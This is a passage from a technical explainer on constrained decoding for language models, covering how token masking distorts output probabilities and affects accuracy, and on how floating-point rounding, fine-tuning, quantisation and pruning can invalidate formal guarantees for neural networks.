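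For simple patterns, the program can list the allowed tokens for every situation in advance. Programming languages are harder, because whether a token is allowed can depend on earlier lines. In *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025) track which variables exist and the type of each. If the code needs a text value next, the mask allows only text, variables that hold text and functions that return it. They built this for a simplified version of the language Lua and used it to generate new abilities for video game characters. They also restricted the language so that every valid script runs without errors and eventually stops.

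Masking suits rules about form, such as a list of forbidden words. It can't block dangerous information, because the model can express the same information in other words.

### Why masking distorts probabilities

Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. The model then continues to a valid ending with probability 0.01 after A and probability 1 after B.

| First token | Probability | Chance of a valid ending | Probability of a valid output | Share of valid outputs | Share under masking |
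|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 8.3% | 90% |
| B | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 91.7% | 10% |

The mask cannot block A, because A can still lead to a valid output. Decoding with the mask therefore picks A 90% of the time and then forces the valid ending, to which the model assigned a very low probability. Without the mask, only about 8% of the model's valid outputs would start with A.

In general, masking changes the probability P(s) of a valid output s to

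P(s) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

where Z_t is the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens at step t. For the output that starts with A, the product is 0.01, so its probability rises a hundredfold, from 0.009 to 0.9. For B the product is 1, so nothing changes. Masking thus favours outputs that required it to override the model most.

A simple way to get the right shares is to generate whole outputs without a mask and discard the invalid ones. In the example, 10.9% of outputs are valid, so getting a valid one takes about nine attempts on average. For a long program in a strict language, it could take millions.

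*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example from programming. A model had to complete a line that calculates the rank of a matrix with PyTorch, a software library. Its first choice, `matrix_rank`, had a probability of 57.44%, but newer versions of PyTorch no longer include that function. Its second choice, the correct `linalg.matrix_rank`, had 19.21%. With masking, the most likely result was `matrix_power`, which does something else. Its probability rose from 0.20% to 57.70% because it starts with the same tokens as `matrix_rank`, and the mask blocked "rank" only after "matrix_" had been written and could not be undone.

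AdapTrack lets the program go back. In the example with A and B, it first picks A with probability 0.9. After finding that only 1% of A's endings are valid, it lowers A's share to 8.3%. It therefore keeps A with probability 0.083/0.9, or about 9.2%, and otherwise switches to B. It ends up choosing A in 0.9 × 9.2%, or 8.3%, of cases, which is the correct share. On a test built around renamed functions, AdapTrack produced up to 4.6 times as many correct answers as plain masking. On two general programming tests, the largest improvements were 7.84% and 6.42%.

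### Does masking make answers better or worse?

In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) found large losses in accuracy when they tested six models on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. They separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model size (billions of weights) | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that describes the format | Same prompt with masking |
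|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.6 | 20.6 | 6.0 |
| 1.5 | 45.6 | 41.4 | 15.0 |
| 3 | 54.2 | 50.3 | 33.4 |
| 7 | 71.4 | 71.2 | 43.6 |
| 8 | 39.2 | 38.0 | 28.6 |
| 14 | 76.0 | 70.8 | 47.6 |

Describing the format cost at most 5.2 points, while masking cost a further 9 to 28 points.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (*Constrained Decoding*, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion in tests of eleven open models. In one task, a model had to join the last letters of four names. It first reasoned freely, and a second model then extracted the answer. Masking the second step so that the answer had to be exactly four letters raised the accuracy of all six models compared by 2.8 to 5.8 points. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the losses in earlier studies to differences in prompts and formats.

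They also prove that masking cannot lower the probability of the correct answer, provided that the answer is valid and the reasoning before it stays the same. This follows from the formula above, because each Z_t is at most 1. Masking therefore does no harm compared with counting invalid outputs as failures, but it can still distort the probabilities and do much worse than discarding invalid outputs and trying again. If B leads to the correct answer in the earlier example, masking leaves its probability at 0.1, while discarding and retrying raises it to 0.92.

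The two sets of experiments also differ in what they mask. In one example from Reddy and colleagues, the format has a single field for the final answer, which leaves no room for working. Without a mask, the model can ignore the format, solve the problem step by step and still be marked correct. Some of the measured loss therefore probably comes from the missing working rather than from distorted probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues hold the reasoning fixed in their main comparison and count answers in the wrong format as errors, which favours masking.

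Both papers support letting the model reason freely and masking only the final answer. When Reddy and colleagues had models write an unrestricted draft first, the smallest model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 15.2% to 39.0%. The largest model's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 47.6% to 58.6%, still below its 70.8% without masking. Nguyen and colleagues found that four of six models were 13 to 21 points less accurate when they had to reason inside the format than when they reasoned freely first.

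### Incomplete rules and outputs that never end

The theorem requires the mask to allow the correct answer, but a mask for a programming language may not. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, tested a mask that enforces TypeScript's type rules. The mask is incomplete, meaning that it rejects some valid programs, which is a form of over-enforcement. For example, it doesn't allow a function to refer to another function that appears further down.

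Across six models and about 100,000 generated programs, masking usually reduced the share of programs that passed their tests and never significantly increased it. For one model with 32 billion weights, the share fell from 82.3% to 72.3%. When the mask blocks the model's most likely next step, the model has to continue with code to which it assigns a low probability, and it often produces rambling output until it reaches the length or time limit. On one benchmark, the smallest model reached one of these limits in 6.4% of masked runs and 0.1% of unmasked runs.

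Biagiola and colleagues reduced the problem by training the models on code that the mask accepts, which cut the number of runs that reached the time limit by 53% to 73%. In a separate experiment with grammar rules, a complete mask, meaning one that accepts everything the format allows, increased the share of correct programs by 2.5% for a large model and by up to 54% for a small one. Incomplete masks reduced that share by up to 97%.

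Even a complete mask does not ensure that the output ends. If the rule is "one or more digits", every further digit is allowed, so the mask never forces the model to stop. Li, Rahili and Zhao faced this problem because their program generates code in short segments and has to detect when each one is finished. They require every segment to finish with an end marker, such as the closing bracket after the last number in a list. The model can then end the number by generating the bracket, but nothing forces it to.

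Cutting the output off at a maximum length can leave half a program or an unclosed bracket, which breaks the format. A developer who needs a firm guarantee has to build the limit into the rules instead, for example by allowing at most ten digits. For a whole document, the mask must also block any token that would leave too little room for a valid ending.

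## What a guarantee assumes about the deployed model

A token mask guarantees a valid format only while a program applies it and its grammar is correct. Other guarantees have similar conditions. A proof, for example, covers a mathematical model of the network, a stated property and a stated region of inputs. The deployed network runs on real hardware, its inputs may fall outside that region, and someone may later change its weights. The stated property may also fail to capture what the designers wanted.

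### Rounding and the order of addition

Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers usually store numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant binary digits. The common 32-bit format keeps 24, so it can store 16,777,216 (2²⁴) and 16,777,218 but not the number between them. The order of additions therefore matters:

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

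In the first line, the computer rounds the sum in brackets back to 16,777,216. The 64-bit format gives 1 both times. A neuron may add hundreds of products, in an order that depends on the processor, the software and how many inputs the computer handles at once.

Rounding can break a property that holds by design. The activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), always rises in exact arithmetic, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that it sometimes falls in 32-bit arithmetic. For example, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. The computer rounds the second denominator up to 16.00000381, so the denominator grows by a larger proportion than x.

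ReLU networks with non-negative weights avoid this problem if the order of operations is fixed. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so the result of each rounded multiplication or addition still cannot fall when an input rises. Group averaging is more vulnerable to the problem because rotating an image changes the order in which the program adds the outputs, which can change the last digits of the average.

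### Verifiers that are sound only in theory

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two kinds of soundness. A theoretically sound verifier correctly bounds the output of the network computed in exact arithmetic, while a practically sound one bounds every output the deployed network could produce, whatever order of operations the computer uses. They prove that a theoretically sound verifier is not necessarily practically sound. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic does not help, because the deployed network still rounds.

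To test this, they built digit classifiers that behave normally in some computing environments and wrongly in others. On a graphics processor, one of them classified 0.11% of test images correctly when the software processed one image at a time, and 98.11% when it processed ten at a time.

They then ran eight well-known verifiers, including versions of CROWN, on four such networks. Every verifier missed the fault in at least two of them. One of these two failed in ordinary use when the precision changed between 32 and 64 bits. The other did not fail in any of the eight environments tested, though some possible orders of addition would trigger its fault.

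These networks came from a deliberate attack, so the results do not show how often rounding invalidates a proof for a network trained normally. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested both ordinary and deliberately altered networks. In three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only for input changes of length about two millionths or less. A search at the usual radii, such as 0.3 for handwritten digits, found none. Murray then altered the digit classifier's weights to magnify rounding errors while barely changing its accuracy, and the search refuted 24 of 9,549 certificates at the usual radius. In an altered CIFAR-10 classifier, it refuted 7.9% of certificates.

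Rounding therefore seems a minor risk for a network from a trusted source and a serious one for a network from a stranger.

### What it costs to account for rounding

Murray's solution is to add an allowance for rounding to the Lipschitz check described earlier. It certifies an answer if

gap between the top two scores > Lδ + E

where L limits how fast the gap can change in exact arithmetic, δ is the radius, and E limits the total effect of rounding on the gap, both at the input and anywhere within δ of it. The separate term is necessary because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so no value of L is large enough on its own.

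On five of six networks, this allowance reduced the share of certified test inputs by 0.2 to 6.1 percentage points. On the sixth, a CIFAR-10 network, the share fell from 46.1% to 18.9%. CIFAR-10 images have many input values, which makes the possible rounding error large compared with the small radius. Network size does not explain the drop, since another network with the same hidden layers lost only 1.2 points. Basing the allowance on the rounding error measured against a 64-bit run raised the CIFAR-10 share to 33.0%.

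Each check took a few milliseconds on a laptop. The networks had up to 12 hidden layers, far fewer than the largest Lipschitz-bounded networks. In 16-bit arithmetic, which many AI chips use to save time, the method certified nothing. Murray's theory also does not cover hardware that breaks the standard rounding rules.

Software verifiers can instead check the program that runs the network, including its exact order of operations. Manino and colleagues gave eight of them 912 test cases, from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 weights. With 15 minutes per case, the verifiers gave the right verdict in 11% of cases on average, a wrong one in 3%, and no verdict in the rest. ESBMC solved 162 cases, the most of any verifier that gave no wrong verdicts. Most successes involved single functions or layers, so these tools cannot yet replace network verifiers.

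Engineers can also make the computation predictable. Szász and colleagues point out that interval bounds are sound in practice if they follow the deployed network's order of operations, precision and rounding rules. This requires a computer that always adds in the same order, and *TAO* (2025) notes that removing such variation slows computation and takes engineering work. The car-parts maker Continental, which works with Szász's group, announced in slides (2026) a verifier designed to handle different orders of addition.

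### A rule that misses its purpose

Exact arithmetic cannot fix a badly chosen rule. In the robot test by Zhao and colleagues, the network outputs a forward speed and a turning rate, and the projection layer limits both near obstacles. For a robot driving straight at a flat wall, such a rule might limit its speed in metres per second to its distance from the wall in metres. Half a metre away, the robot could approach at up to half a metre per second.

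A robot that stands still always obeys this rule, so the robot that got stuck when Zhao and colleagues added the projection only after training was still within its limits. If the rules also required a minimum speed towards the goal, there might be no action close to a wall that satisfies both. It works better to reward progress in the training loss and let the projection layer enforce safety, as Zhao and colleagues did in their main experiment.

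The robot can also crash while the rule holds. If a faulty sensor reports half a metre when the wall is 20 centimetres away, the layer permits a speed that is too high. If an obstacle is missing from the robot's map, the layer does not limit the robot's approach to it. Zhao and colleagues warn that their guarantee does not ensure that the constraints are complete or the robot model is accurate.

The stated input region can also omit dangerous situations. A proof of the ACAS Xu rule about an intruder straight ahead does not cover an intruder at 1,499 feet, because the rule starts at 1,500 feet. A program can easily check whether an input is inside the proved region and warn if it is not, but deciding whether the region includes every dangerous situation takes knowledge of aviation.

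### After fine-tuning, quantisation or pruning

Companies often change a network after testing it. Fine-tuning trains it further, quantisation stores its weights with fewer digits, and pruning deletes some of the weights.

Monotonicity illustrates why some guarantees survive rounding and pruning better than others. Suppose three neurons contribute 1.24, 1.24 and −2.47 to a network's slope. The total is 0.01, so a verifier confirms that the output rises. Rounding each contribution to one decimal place gives 1.2 + 1.2 − 2.5 = −0.1, and the output now falls. In a network with only non-negative weights, every contribution is zero or positive, and ordinary rounding or pruning cannot make any of them negative.

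| What enforces the property | When it survives a change | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights | Training keeps the sign constraint | Someone fine-tunes the final weights without it |
| Filters shared across rotations | All copies stay identical | Pruning deletes a weight from one copy |
| Protected attribute left out | Nobody adds it back | A new version includes it as an input |
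| Projection layer or token mask | It stays attached | Someone runs the network without it |
| Verified weights | A new verification succeeds | Any change to the weights |

Some structures survive rounding only approximately. An orthogonal matrix that rotates by 45 degrees contains 0.707. Rounding to the nearest quarter changes this to 0.75, so the matrix now stretches distances by 6%. Twelve such layers would roughly double them, and robustness certificates computed before rounding would be about twice as large as they should be. The engineer has to compute a new Lipschitz bound from the rounded weights.

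A projection layer's proof does not depend on the weights of the network underneath, so if that network is fine-tuned or pruned, the layer's outputs may get worse but will still obey the limits. Changing the limits can be riskier. Zhao and colleagues' robot test had more limits than HardNet's formula can handle, and the robot using HardNet hit obstacles.

### Verifying changed weights again

Retraining a network can break a property that was verified earlier. *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (2024) gives an example in which retraining an ACAS Xu network broke its third property, the rule about an intruder straight ahead. Correcting the last layer restored the property but may have reduced accuracy. In the same example, a digit classifier remained robust around all 25 chosen images, mainly because the retraining data had been designed to preserve that property.

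Quantisation can have the same effect. *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which networks that had been proved robust in floating point became vulnerable to attacks after quantisation. Its method therefore includes the rounding steps in the interval bounds during training and verifies the quantised network itself.

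Integer arithmetic has an advantage here, because the order of additions does not matter unless a sum grows too large to store. But verification can still be very slow. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proves that one general form of the problem is PSPACE-hard, at least as hard as any problem solvable with unlimited time and an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input.

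Engineers can verify a changed network faster by reusing the proof for the original. Many verifiers split a problem into cases according to which neurons are on, then prove each case. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that starts from the splits that worked for the original network. This made verification of changed networks 2.4 times as fast on average for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for ACAS Xu.

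How much of a proof carries over depends on the change. Li and Li (2025), in *MUC-G4*, checked which parts of old proofs remained valid. For quantised ACAS Xu networks, at least 90% of each proof remained valid. After pruning removed a fifth of the connections in small digit classifiers, about one proof in six kept no more than 20% of its parts. When a part no longer holds, the verifier has to check that case again, but the property may still hold. Li and Li report speed-ups of about 14-fold and 9-fold, larger than those of Ugare and colleagues, but they compared their method with a basic solver rather than a leading verifier.

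Another option is to limit the change itself. *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2025) presents a way to quantise a network that provably preserves its classifications and reduces the computation needed to run it by a factor of 3.8 on average. If every input keeps its class, any property that depends only on the class, such as robustness, still holds.

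*Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) describes proofs that a fine-tuned model differs from a trusted one only in an approved way, without revealing the fine-tuned model's weights. Such a proof could help show that a property survives fine-tuning if the original network satisfied it with a margin, but the proof is not enough by itself. In the one-weight model, the output limit holds as long as w is at most 1. If w is 0.9 and fine-tuning can change it by at most 0.1, the limit still holds. If training with a penalty or projection has left w at exactly 1, any increase violates the limit.

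### What is lost at each strength

A heuristic enforcer comes without a proof, but its test results may no longer apply if the model changes after testing. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) found a consistent trade-off between accuracy and robustness to attacks across seven ways of fine-tuning. The engineer can measure violations again, usually quickly.

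When a certified enforcer's assumptions fail, it may keep issuing certificates that are wrong but look just like valid ones. Some certificates are easy to renew when the network changes. Murray's method computes new bounds in at most a few minutes, and randomised smoothing needs no such step because its certificates come from the votes of whichever network is in use.

Once its assumptions fail, a guaranteed enforcer is no better than an untested heuristic one, and people may have removed other safeguards because they trusted the proof. The violations may be tiny if the cause is rounding in an ordinary network, or large if someone has detached the projection layer.

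When a rule applies to one output at a time, the run-time check described for power grids also catches violations caused by rounding or changed weights, but it does not detect that the rule itself was badly chosen.
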